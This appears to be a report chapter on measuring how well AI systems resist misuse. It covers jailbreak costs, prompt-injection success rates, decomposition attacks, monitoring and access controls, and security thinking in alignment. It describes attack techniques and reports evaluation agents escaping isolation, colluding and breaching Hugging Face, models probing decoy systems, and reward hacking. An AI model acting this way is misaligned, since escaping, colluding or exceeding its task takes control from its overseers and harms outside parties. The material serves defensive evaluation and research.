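| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |

A defence that stops 99% of attempts will probably fail against an attacker who can send 300 emails. If each email independently has a 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is about 95%. Halving the 1% to 0.5% helps less than it seems to, because the attacker can get back to 95% by sending about 600 emails.

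Adaptive attackers make the formula unreliable, because they learn from each attempt. The reinforcement-learning attack on Data Sentinel, for example, did badly at first, then found a few candidates that partly worked and improved rapidly. Imagine an attacker whose first 20 attempts each have a 1% chance of success, and who learns enough from them to raise the chance to 20% for the next 20. Someone who measured only the early attempts would predict a 33% chance of success within 40 attempts. The true chance is

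1 − 0.99^20 × 0.80^20 ≈ 99%

The formula can also be too pessimistic. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests of that model by the security company Gray Swan, in which attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula would predict 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100.

This is probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If attacks succeed 10% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the other half, the average success rate for a single attempt is 5%. But even a million attempts per scenario would succeed in only half of the scenarios. Testers therefore can't calculate the risk from repeated attacks using the single-attempt rate. They have to measure it by making as many attempts as their threat model allows.

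An attacker may make only a small share of its attempts on the real system. OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red and tried it on an AI-run vending machine in its office. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that GPT-Red practised in a simulation before attacking the real machine. It achieved all three of its goals, including cancelling another customer's order. A limit on attempts at the real machine wouldn't have applied to the practice.

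### How much effort a break takes

Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has a great deal of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. They still accept defences that would take more computing power to break than anyone has. Encryption, for example, is useful even though an attacker with unlimited computing power could guess any key. But the researchers don't think a defence deserves the same credit if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in 24 hours.

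A defence can last longer than a day without lasting forever, and one that costs an attacker a million dollars to break may be good enough for a web shop. Testers can account for this by reporting how much effort a break took, which Saltzer and Schroeder called the work factor.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure effort in computing. They compare a model that writes a defamatory article at once with one that refuses nine times and gives in on the tenth attempt. If a test allows ten attempts, both models fail 100% of the time, though the second was about ten times as much work. For each use of a model, the researchers estimate the number of arithmetic operations as

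operations ≈ 2 × N × L

where N is the number of weights and L the number of tokens. A model with 7 billion weights needs about 3.5 trillion operations for 250 tokens. The researchers then calculated how many operations an attack used, on average per request, before it had succeeded on half of 200 harmful requests. The table compares a gradient attack with a much simpler one that puts each request into ready-made templates. Attackers had up to ten steps.

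| Model | Gradient attack: trillions of operations | Gradient attack: final success rate | Templates: trillions of operations | Templates: final success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 399.7 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | Never reached half | 36% | 21.2 | 86% |
| The same with extra safety training | 189.0 | 67% | 24.5 | 83% |

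The gradient attack took 20 times as much effort against the larger Qwen2.5 model, but template attacks took only 2.8 times as much. An attacker can choose the easier method, so by Schneier's rule for OR nodes, only the 2.8-fold increase counts. Extra safety training made Qwen3 slightly more resistant to templates and much less resistant to the gradient attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this is because the training used natural-language attacks, which look nothing like the strings a gradient attack finds.

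None of these attacks takes enough computation to deter a determined attacker. A gradient attack on all 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on a single graphics processor, or at most three minutes per request. The operation counts look too low. The researchers say the counts include the model that judged the answers, but by their own formula one judgement takes about 30 trillion operations, more than most of the totals for templates.

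A more basic limitation is that none of the attacks adapted to a defence. The number of operations an attack takes is only an upper limit on the number needed to break a model, because someone may find a method that takes fewer. Saltzer and Schroeder worried about this, and counting operations more precisely doesn't solve the problem.

Other researchers measure an attacker's effort in money. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (FAR.AI, 2026) gives the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as an attack that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biological weapons. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI puts the cost for those two above $14,200.

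That last figure applies only to this search, which combined more than 60 published techniques. Someone with an unpublished technique might pay far less. The Grok results also show how much skill matters. FAR.AI found 63 universal jailbreaks with 1,000 random combinations and 385 with 500 expert-guided ones.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its own specialists need to find jailbreaks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two models released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 40 times as long for one as for the other. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, describes the time needed rising from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. He attributes such gains to engineering work rather than to more capable models, since a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation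 in jailbreak resistance.

AISI's specialists still broke every system they tested. Seven hours is much less than the several days RAND assumes its least capable attacker will spend, although that attacker may lack the specialists' skill. A universal jailbreak also only has to be found once. If the finder shares it with 1,000 people, the seven hours of work average about 25 seconds per person.

Companies can also run bug bounties, paying outsiders to look for breaks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, separate models that screen requests on dangerous subjects. Value the Markets' *Anthropic Addresses Jailbreak Claims Against Claude Fable 5 AI Model* reports that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours on a bounty before the release without finding a universal jailbreak. This agrees with FAR.AI's result, and the search was much longer than AISI's seven hours.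 But those hours could have come from skilled people or from beginners, and skilled people who find a jailbreak may prefer to sell it elsewhere.

Shortly after the release, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Outsiders can settle such disputes more easily if the company has published its definition of a jailbreak beforehand.

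### Recent figures for prompt injection

Some developers now publish success rates for repeated prompt injections in their system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes figures from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5. They show how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts:

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
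|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |

Some newer models are close to Opus 5's level. In late 2026 Gray Swan launched a public tracker, which the company says it funds independently. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and that Anthropic's models did almost as well. The worst result was 94.3%, for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download.

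The test behind the Opus 5 figures is much harder than AgentDojo's standard attack. TechFeed reports that Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan, AISI and AISI's American counterpart, and that it replaced an older test on which Claude models had achieved almost perfect scores. But it uses a collection of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios (The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026)), so it measures resistance to an attacker who tries several prepared attacks rather than one who studies a particular model and revises the attacks.

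Results for Claude Opus 4.8 suggest that it matters whether attackers adapt. In this test, a single attempt succeeded 0.5% of the time. In coding tasks, a single attempt by Gray Swan's adaptive attacker succeeded 7.03% of the time, or 2.09% with Anthropic's extra safeguards, VentureBeat reports. The first test also covered settings other than coding, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap.

The setting can change the result. None of 200 attack attempts against the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even without extra safeguards. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, according to VentureBeat. Extra safeguards lowered the second figure only to 57.1%.

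Anthropic's best result is for Opus 5 in a browser, where attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time against the model alone and in none of 129 scenarios with the company's safeguards on (The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*). As with the 1,000 refused requests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3% (3 ÷ 129), even if attackers chose at random.

OpenAI's figures show why it matters which attacker was used in a test. Help Net Security reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. OpenAI trains GPT-Red and its models together, so that GPT-Red keeps finding new attacks while the models learn to resist them. Nasr and colleagues regard training against attacks that keep improving as the only training that has made image classifiers meaningfully robust, though only against the types of attack it includes.

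The same model's 20% attack success rate in Anthropic's table comes from a test that used other people's attacks, hidden in material the model reads, and allowed 15 attempts. If attempts were independent, a 0.05% success rate per attempt would lead to a success within 15 attempts less than 1% of the time. The type of attack explains part of the difference. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) confirms that OpenAI's own tests found higher success rates when attacks arrived through tools and outside content. A model may also resist the attacker used in its training much better than an unfamiliar one.

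GPT-Red also shows how quickly attackers can improve. In 2025 the crowd in the competition did better than the search program. In OpenAI's later test against the older GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, while people succeeded in only a small share. A robustness figure should therefore include the date of the test, since a model that resisted the best attackers one year may not resist the best attackers the next.

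### What a credible claim of robustness reports

Suppose the architect's supplier says that its mail agent is "robust to prompt injection". To judge this, she needs to know who attacked the agent, what they knew, what counted as a success and how hard they tried. A useful report might contain the following:

| What to report | For the mail agent |
|---|---|
| The attackers | Ten paid specialists, none of whom had worked on the agent |
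| Their knowledge | A full description of the filters and the agent's instructions |
| A success, defined in advance | Private mail reaches an address that the architect hasn't approved |
| The version tested | The model, settings and permissions that customers get, in October 2026 |
| The effort allowed | 20 hours and 500 emails for each specialist |
| The results | Three of the ten succeeded, the fastest after 6 hours and 140 emails |
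| The source of the attacks | All three successful attacks were new, so the agent can't have trained on them |
| The cost to users | The filters blocked 4 of 1,000 genuine emails |

The report should include the settings because they can change the result greatly. In Cisco's tests, turning on reasoning mode in Grok 4.1 Fast cut the attack success rate in conversations from 88.3% to 43.5%. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) also reports that Cisco's researchers found no such difference on any public benchmark or model card they reviewed.

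The supplier should also report results from tests run without the recipient limit. If the agent obeys a hostile email and only the limit stops the message, the architect learns that she depends on the limit and shouldn't relax it for convenience.

Results need the most careful wording when no attack succeeds. Nasr and colleagues point out that no experiment can prove a defence robust, because testers can only try as hard as possible to break it and fail. Similarly, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says of OpenAI's alignment tests that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

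If all ten specialists had failed, it would be safer for the supplier to count specialists than emails, because each specialist's emails are variations on a few ideas. Treating all 5,000 emails as independent tests would suggest that fewer than 0.06% of such emails would succeed. But if 26% of such specialists could break the agent, there would still be a 5% chance that ten chosen at random would all fail (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). The supplier could therefore claim with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in four similar specialists would succeed with the same time and number of emails.

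## Evaluating the whole system rather than single answers

An attack success rate counts forbidden answers and actions, so it misses the harm that people do with permitted ones. Suppose a swindler setting up a fake web shop, which will take payments and never deliver, asks a chatbot for a page layout, 50 product descriptions and a polite email apologising for late deliveries. An honest shopkeeper might ask for the same things, and an inspector who reads the chatbot's answers will find nothing wrong with any of them.

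Something similar happened in a real attack. A man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had used ChatGPT beforehand. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) reports that his questions included whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, and that he didn't ask directly how to build a bomb.

### Filtering by meaning

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argued that no filter on a model's inputs or outputs can guarantee safety without making the model much less useful. They define a filter as a rule that lets permitted texts through and replaces all others with a message such as "I am unable to answer". A developer can define the permitted texts by form, for example by banning every text that contains a listed word. But developers usually care more about meaning, and want to ban texts such as instructions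 for committing a crime, however they are worded.

Language models also write programs, and a developer might want to block any program that deletes other people's files. Rice's theorem, from 1953, implies that no filter can always identify these programs correctly. For example, a program might run a long calculation and then delete the files, so that it does harm only if the calculation ends. A filter that was right about every such program could tell whether any given calculation ever ends, and mathematicians have proved that no procedure can do that. The theorem covers every property of what programs do, except those that all programs have or none have.

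Glukhov and his co-authors grant that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is finite. One could in principle check every possible state of such a computer, but a single kilobyte of memory has about 10^2400 states. The theorem also rules out only a filter that is always right. A filter that blocks every program it can't verify as harmless would never let a harmful one through, though it would block many harmless ones too. Antivirus companies have worked with imperfect detectors for decades, and developers can't use the theorem to estimate how often a good filter would be wrong.

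### Answers that the user can decode

The second argument in *LLM Censorship* applies even to texts of limited length. A user can ask a model to write its answer in code. The coded answer means the same as the original to anyone who can decode it, so a filter that judges meaning should treat both alike. But the filter doesn't know which codes the user knows. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose the filter permits text A and forbids text B.
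2. Some code turns B into A, because a code can pair any text with any other.
3. A filter that sees A can't tell whether the model meant A or was writing B in code.
4. To be safe, the filter must forbid A, and by the same reasoning every other text.

The filter must therefore forbid everything or permit everything.

The weak point is step 2. Let A be "This kettle holds two litres" and B a page of instructions for a weapon. A code that turns this page into this sentence has to contain the page, or nobody could recover the page from the sentence. A user who has the code already has the instructions, so they learn nothing new from the chatbot's remark about the kettle. In the proof, this counts as a leak, but a developer has no reason to worry about it.

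Ordinary ciphers are a more serious problem. Their keys are short and work for any text, so the user can choose a key before knowing the answer, and the content really comes from the model. A coded answer often looks like gibberish, which a developer can block. Some codes produce ordinary-looking sentences instead, but need much more text to carry the same content.

Glukhov and colleagues state two further limits. First, the model must be able to encode its answer correctly. Models in 2023 often failed at this, though tools for running code make it easier. Second, the impossibility result covers only filters that check just the output. A filter that also checks the request may detect that the user has asked for a coded answer.

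A developer can instead ask how much new information each answer could carry. If a service replies only "yes" or "no", each reply carries at most one bit. Glukhov and his co-authors point out that a user could in principle still extract any forbidden text, one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a text of 10,000 characters would take 80,000 replies. A rate limit of 100 requests a day would make this take one account more than two years, and the filter would add nothing to that delay.

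### Harmful wholes from permitted parts

The swindler with the fake shop can do without a code by requesting permitted pieces in separate conversations and putting them together himself. Glukhov and his co-authors call this a "mosaic prompt". A filter that checks one answer at a time has no access to the other answers or the plan. The researchers note that Isaac Asimov found a similar loophole in his fictional Three Laws of Robotics, in which several robots each do something that seems innocent and together they poison someone.

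Taken to its extreme, the argument would make every useful model dangerous, since such a model can write letters and every forbidden text consists of letters. But someone who can put the letters in the right order already knows the text. The paper acknowledges this and says that the risk needs assessing case by case. Splitting up a task helps an attacker only if he knows how the pieces fit together and the model supplies a piece he couldn't easily get elsewhere. The paper concludes that developers should treat misuse as a security problem and use measures such as access controls and user monitoring to manage it.

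### Two models that are each safe

An attacker can also split a task between models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested this in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, using a strong model that refuses harmful requests and a weak one that mostly complies. The attacker gives the hard but harmless parts of the task to the strong model and the easy but harmful parts to the weak one.

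In one experiment, models were asked to write a working program that contained a particular security flaw. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone because it refused. Llama 2 70B usually tried, but succeeded in only about 3% of the 300 cases. Together they succeeded in 43%. Some other pairs gained less. Mistral 7B, another weak model, went from 24% alone to 50% with Opus.

The exact rates are uncertain because a language model, GPT-4, judged the programs. But all Opus did was write sound code in answer to harmless requests, so training it to refuse harmful ones more reliably would not have prevented the misuse. Jones and colleagues recommend that developers keep testing a model after its release, because people may combine it with a new model from another company in a way nobody has tested.

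### Measuring what an attacker learns

If no single answer is forbidden, evaluators need another measure of success. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure how much a series of answers helps an attacker answer a dangerous question. They used multiple-choice questions and a small language model as the attacker, and compared the probability it gave the correct option before and after it had questioned a larger model:

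leakage = p(after) × ln(p(after) ÷ p(before))

An attacker whose confidence rises from 10% to 90% scores 0.9 × ln 9, or about 1.98. An attacker whose confidence rises from 0.1% to 0.9% has also become nine times as confident, but scores only about 0.02. The formula multiplies by the final probability because the second attacker still knows almost nothing.

On biology questions, an attacker that split the question into parts had an average leakage of 0.95, compared with 0.43 for a jailbreak. A filter flagged an average of 0.34 requests per attack when the question was split, compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak. On chemistry questions, the same attacker's advantage could have been due to chance, but a second attacker model did clearly better by splitting questions in both subjects.

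Glukhov and colleagues also worked out what it would cost to guarantee a limit on leakage. In their scheme, the service gives the real answer with probability t and otherwise returns a blank:

t = leakage allowed per answer ÷ the most that one answer could leak

Suppose one answer could leak up to 0.5, and the developer wants no more than 0.5 to leak over 100 answers. If the answers don't reinforce one another, each may leak 0.005 on average, so t, the share of questions that get a real answer, is 0.005 ÷ 0.5, or 1%. Honest users, like everyone else, would get 99 blanks for every real answer. A company might accept this for a few dangerous subjects but not for biology in general.

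Brown and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models. They wrote 50 biology questions that models with strong safety training refused to answer and weak models got wrong. The table shows how often an attacker got the right answer by asking directly, by using the best of four jailbreaks, and by splitting up the question.

| Model | Direct question | Best jailbreak | Question split up |
|---|---|---|---|
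| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

For GPT-5, the hardest model to jailbreak, splitting up the question worked far better than any jailbreak. For the other models, it worked about as well or slightly worse. The rise from 1.3% to 50.6% exaggerates what the attacker gained, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. If each question has four options, guessing would score about 25%, so the attacker gained about 26 percentage points over guessing. The answer key is also uncertain, since the researchers treated an answer as correct if three strong models agreed on it.

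### Safety as a property of the system

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally, in *AI safety is not a model property*, that a model can lack the context needed to detect misuse. Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The text might only say that a deadline is near and the attachment needs attention. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model doesn't have access to when it writes the email. To reliably refuse every phishing email, a model would have to refuse to write any emails.

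Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model. Email scanners, for example, can check links and attachments whether a person or a model wrote the message. They still want experts to attack models before release, but as a way to get early warning of what criminals will be able to do. They consider it pointless to ask whether someone can misuse a model, because the answer is always yes. Lucas adds in *FAFO* that companies often replace the model inside a product, and that tests of the model alone give no assurance about the finished product.

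Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so a model should refuse to produce it. They also think their argument applies less strongly to other failures, such as accidents and prompt injection.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works best when harmful and harmless uses need the same text. In other cases, a model's refusals can still help. In the tests by Brown and colleagues, attackers who split their questions into pieces got 82% right with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which seldom refused, and 51% with GPT-5, which refused nearly all the original questions and about half of the pieces. The models may differ in other ways, but refusals probably explain much of the gap. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to them, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it.

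### When anyone can download the model

The model itself matters more once a developer has published its weights. Anyone can then run it on their own computer, where the developer can't suspend their account or notice a suspicious series of questions. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that developers can no longer see what people use the model for. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that users can trivially switch off content filters.

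According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people can undo a downloaded model's safety training, including its refusals, by training it further. They can't easily change how much it knew in the first place. Testing the refusals a model had on release therefore reveals little about what it can do after retraining. For this reason, the Singapore Consensus recommends that evaluators retrain an open model for harmful purposes themselves and then measure what it can do.

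Developers can also remove dangerous subjects from the training data, so the model never learns them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites evidence that this is more robust, but calls the methods for protecting open models immature. Some safeguards outside the model remain. Email scanners still work, and the largest models need so much computing power and expertise that mainly well-resourced groups can run and retrain them.

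### Accounts, rate limits and monitoring

A company that keeps its weights private can observe how people use its model, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a notable advantage. Someone who reviews an account with hundreds of requests has far more to go on than a model that judges one request. Evaluators of such a service can test its controls as well as its answers:

| Control | What evaluators can try | What it depends on |
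|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Opening a new account after a suspension | Checks of identity or payment that make new accounts costly |
| Rate limits | Working out how much someone could learn at the highest permitted rate | The attacker not having many accounts |
| Monitoring across sessions | Spreading one task over several weeks | Being able to link the sessions |
| Tiered access | Getting into a higher tier without approval | Careful vetting and secure logins |

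The controls depend on one another. The user who needed 80,000 one-bit replies could get them in a day with 800 accounts, so the rate limit achieves little if accounts are free. If each account costs $20, getting the text this way would cost $16,000.

Monitoring a user's whole history helps. Brown and colleagues measured how often a detector ranked a harmful case above a harmless one, where guessing would score 50%. A standard filter that read one request at a time scored 71% on jailbreaks but only 60% on the pieces of split-up questions. In another test, a larger detector improved from 71% to 86% when it could read the 30 most suspicious requests in each user's history. Reading the latest requests instead worked badly, because an attacker can bury the suspicious ones under harmless ones. When attackers did this, even selecting the most suspicious requests produced many more false alarms.

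Checking each account's history doesn't help if the attacker spreads the task over several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that groups similar requests from all users and judges each group as a whole. It caught more of these attacks than standard monitors did, with little delay for most users.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, explain why this can't always work. Suppose three new accounts each ask for one piece of a harmful task. They may belong to one attacker or to three strangers. If the service sees exactly the same requests in both cases, it has to make the same decision in both.

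The researchers tested defences on 91 tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. They required a defence to block no more than 1% of these harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. In the main test, the best defence within these limits let 97.6% of attacks succeed. With exact information about what each request would provide, a defence that counted the pieces across all accounts could stop every attack, but only by refusing 22% of the harmless requests.

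An ideal monitor would do better if honest users kept the same accounts and attackers used new ones. It could then stop every attack while blocking about 0.8% of harmless requests, if each attacker tried only once. With two attempts, 37% of attacks succeeded, and with 16 attempts, 92% did.

An adapted version of the grouping method blocked nothing within the limits. The two studies are compatible if grouping works mainly when few honest users want the same things, and Sun and colleagues found that some defences performed better in that case. They had to construct their test traffic because public data don't reliably show which accounts belong to the same person or who combines the answers. Their results therefore don't show how common such attacks are. All the remedies they list rely on something other than the requests, such as identity checks, payment or limits on what each user may do.

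Evaluators can also measure misuse without testing each control. In an uplift trial, one group of people attempts a task with access to a model, another group attempts it without access, and the evaluators compare the results. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that automated tests reproduce the back-and-forth of real misuse poorly. People in a trial can split up the task, use other tools and try again, as an attacker would.

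### Restricted access to GPT-6 Astra

A company might want to know who is asking its model for help with cybersecurity. A hospital's engineer and someone who wants to steal the hospital's records may both ask the model to find flaws in the hospital's software, and the same answer would help the engineer repair the flaws or the thief exploit them.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) describes a combination of basic safeguards for all users and a programme for people who defend computer systems. The programme gives legitimate experts more capable and more permissive models, in graduated tiers.

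The programme became more important with GPT-6 Astra, which *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as OpenAI's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. With suitable tools, a model at this level can find previously unknown flaws and work out how to attack a range of well-defended targets largely by itself. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

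Only a small group of testers received the full cyber capabilities. Fortune (2026) reports that they include the US government, organisations that protect critical infrastructure and companies in the trusted-access programme. OpenAI declined to name them. The company also warned that its safeguards may mistakenly flag other users' legitimate work (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026)).

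In tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*. The protection this gives depends on the rest of the system. If each attempt independently has an 8.5% chance of success, someone who makes ten attempts has a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. If the service suspends an account after three refusals, the chance falls to 23% (1 − 0.915^3), but it rises again if the person can open another account.

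The higher tiers depend on other assumptions, for example that OpenAI vets applicants well, that the applicants' employees are honest and that nobody steals their logins. A thief may be using an approved defender's laptop, as with the web shop's clerk. Outsiders can't easily check the vetting without knowing who has access. Fortune reports that OpenAI regards sales for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, which gives it a commercial reason to approve more customers.

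Even perfect vetting would protect only this model. The Singapore Consensus estimates that open models are only several months behind the best private ones. If that is true of cyber capabilities, restricting access gives defenders several months to find and fix flaws before attackers can download a similar model.

### The test as part of the threat model

Evaluators sometimes switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do, and rely on an isolated environment to prevent harm. That environment needs a threat model too. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in OpenAI's own cybersecurity evaluations, with reduced safeguards. The safety of these evaluations depended on several assumptions:

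- *The agents could not reach the internet.* They did, and from there they reached Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).
- *They would do only what their tasks required.* OpenAI found that their actions were at odds with the goals of those tasks.
- *They would not organise anything together.* A review by two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, describes how they collaborated on the attack.
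- *Someone would notice an escape in time.* OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports.

OpenAI (2026) announced the incident on 21 July and later said it was working with outside advisers. On 26 August it published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood published their 91-page analysis the same day. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. But CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour had emerged in May, so outsiders have to rely mainly on the company's own account for the earlier weeks.

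OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists the company's changes, which include tighter network and access controls, stricter confinement of running programs, regular security tests of the research systems, and closer monitoring of what models do and the reasoning they write down. OpenAI is also changing how it trains models and centralising its response to incidents. The National CIO Review reports that OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation and monitoring.

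The technical report also claims that the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products would have detected the incident. Nobody can confirm this from the incident itself, because those safeguards weren't running. If the claim is right, the evaluators removed more protection than they needed to. They have to switch off a model's refusals to measure what it can do, but they can still run a separate monitor that stops any connection to an outside system.

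OpenAI later used decoys to test whether its models would enter prohibited systems when a task was difficult. Without the safeguards used in products, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to enter the decoys in 56% of comparable tests, while Astra stayed within its task, according to The National CIO Review. Models may behave differently when they are being tested, so the next evaluation still needs isolation despite Astra's result.

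## Whether security thinking carries over to alignment

In most of the attacks described so far, a user, a thief or a stranger sending an email wanted the system to fail. But nobody asked OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face. Developers try to prevent such behaviour through alignment, which here means training a model to have the aims they intend. Researchers disagree about how much security thinking helps with alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky considers security thinking essential. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom from AI at about 5%, argued in 2023 that training a model has little in common with defending a computer.

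### Designs that don't depend on a guess

Yudkowsky interrupts the fictional MIRI dialogue to describe a conversation he had about an AI that improves itself. He had suggested measuring how fast the AI improves, in case a breakthrough came while it was running overnight. The other person thought such rapid progress unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that nobody should have to guess, because if an AI would hurt its makers as soon as it improved fast enough, they have written the wrong code.

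He would have the software measure the improvement and suspend the AI at a set limit until a programmer has checked it. This works whether the improvement takes a week or a millisecond, whereas a person with a stop button can help only if trouble develops more slowly than they react. For the same reason, he would let the AI use new abilities only after an operator has approved them, which is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

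The design removes an assumption about speed but adds others, for example that the software measures improvement correctly and that the AI can't tamper with the measurement. Yudkowsky accepts that the design might fail because an assumption like these is wrong. He considers that better than a system that is dangerous even when it works as intended.

He wants the AI's aims to meet the same standard. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, a fuller statement of his view, proposes an "Omni Test" of whether an AI would hurt us if it knew everything and could do anything. If it would, its makers are relying on limits to its knowledge and power to keep us safe. Locked rooms and similar precautions may be worth having, but the first line of defence should be an AI that doesn't want to hurt anyone. The article compares failing the test to a space probe whose software would crash if seven planets lined up.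 NASA would fix the software without asking how likely that is, because the probe isn't supposed to crash.

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an ideal agent, fails the test. It does whatever brings it the most reward, and Hutter imagined that its programmers would train it by controlling the reward. Nick Hay, a student of his, pointed out that AIXI could get even more reward by seizing control of the reward signal. It would therefore do what the programmers rewarded only while it was too weak to seize that control.

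People can work out what AIXI would do with unlimited power because it is a formula, but nobody can do this for a language model, whose aims, if it has any, depend on billions of weights. Developers can use the Omni Test to reject a design on paper, but not to work out how to train a model that passes.

Yudkowsky's sequel to the dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, suggests that the security mindset may be necessary wherever a complex system must withstand strong optimisation, from outside or inside. Optimisation is a search through many possibilities for the ones that score best on some measure. An attacker looking for bad inputs is optimising, and so is a training algorithm looking for weights that earn more reward.

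A commenter on the Arbital article says it conflates two problems. In the first, developers train a system to pursue X, and X turns out to be the wrong thing to want. In the second, they train it to pursue X but get a system that pursues Y, which happened to correlate with X during training. The commenter accepts that both are problems, but says the article asserts without argument that they resemble a fight against an intelligent enemy.

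The reply is that designers have to find the loopholes in X before the AI does, so their search competes with the AI's, and that a sufficiently advanced system that pursues Y may pretend to pursue X. The first point holds even if the AI isn't hostile. If the web shop rewarded its chatbot for high customer ratings, the chatbot might learn to give everyone a voucher. Someone with the security mindset would probably notice this loophole before training started.

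### Six lessons from computer security

Williams-King and colleagues draw six lessons for AI from the history of computer security. The table's last column, which is not theirs, shows who or what is looking for the gaps.

| Lesson from security | Counterpart in AI | Who or what looks for gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders can't win while code and data have no clear boundary | Prompt injection | An attacker |
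| Defenders fall behind when new attacks cost far less than new defences | Jailbreaks | An attacker |
| Security added to a finished design leaves gaps | Safety training that comes after the model has learned everything else | Mostly an attacker |
| Participants whose incentives differ from the common goal exploit the rules | Reward hacking, where a model earns reward without doing what its makers wanted | The training algorithm, or the model |
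| A malicious program can behave well while someone is testing it | A model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them | The model |
| Engineers need mathematical guarantees where failure would be catastrophic | Very capable AI | Any of these |

They also predict that attackers will keep winning until developers find more principled defences, and that it will be hard to keep control of a model in the long run and to reward it for the right things. The first prediction has only partly held up, because the best-defended models now take far more effort to jailbreak. The second concerns alignment and is based on the last three lessons.

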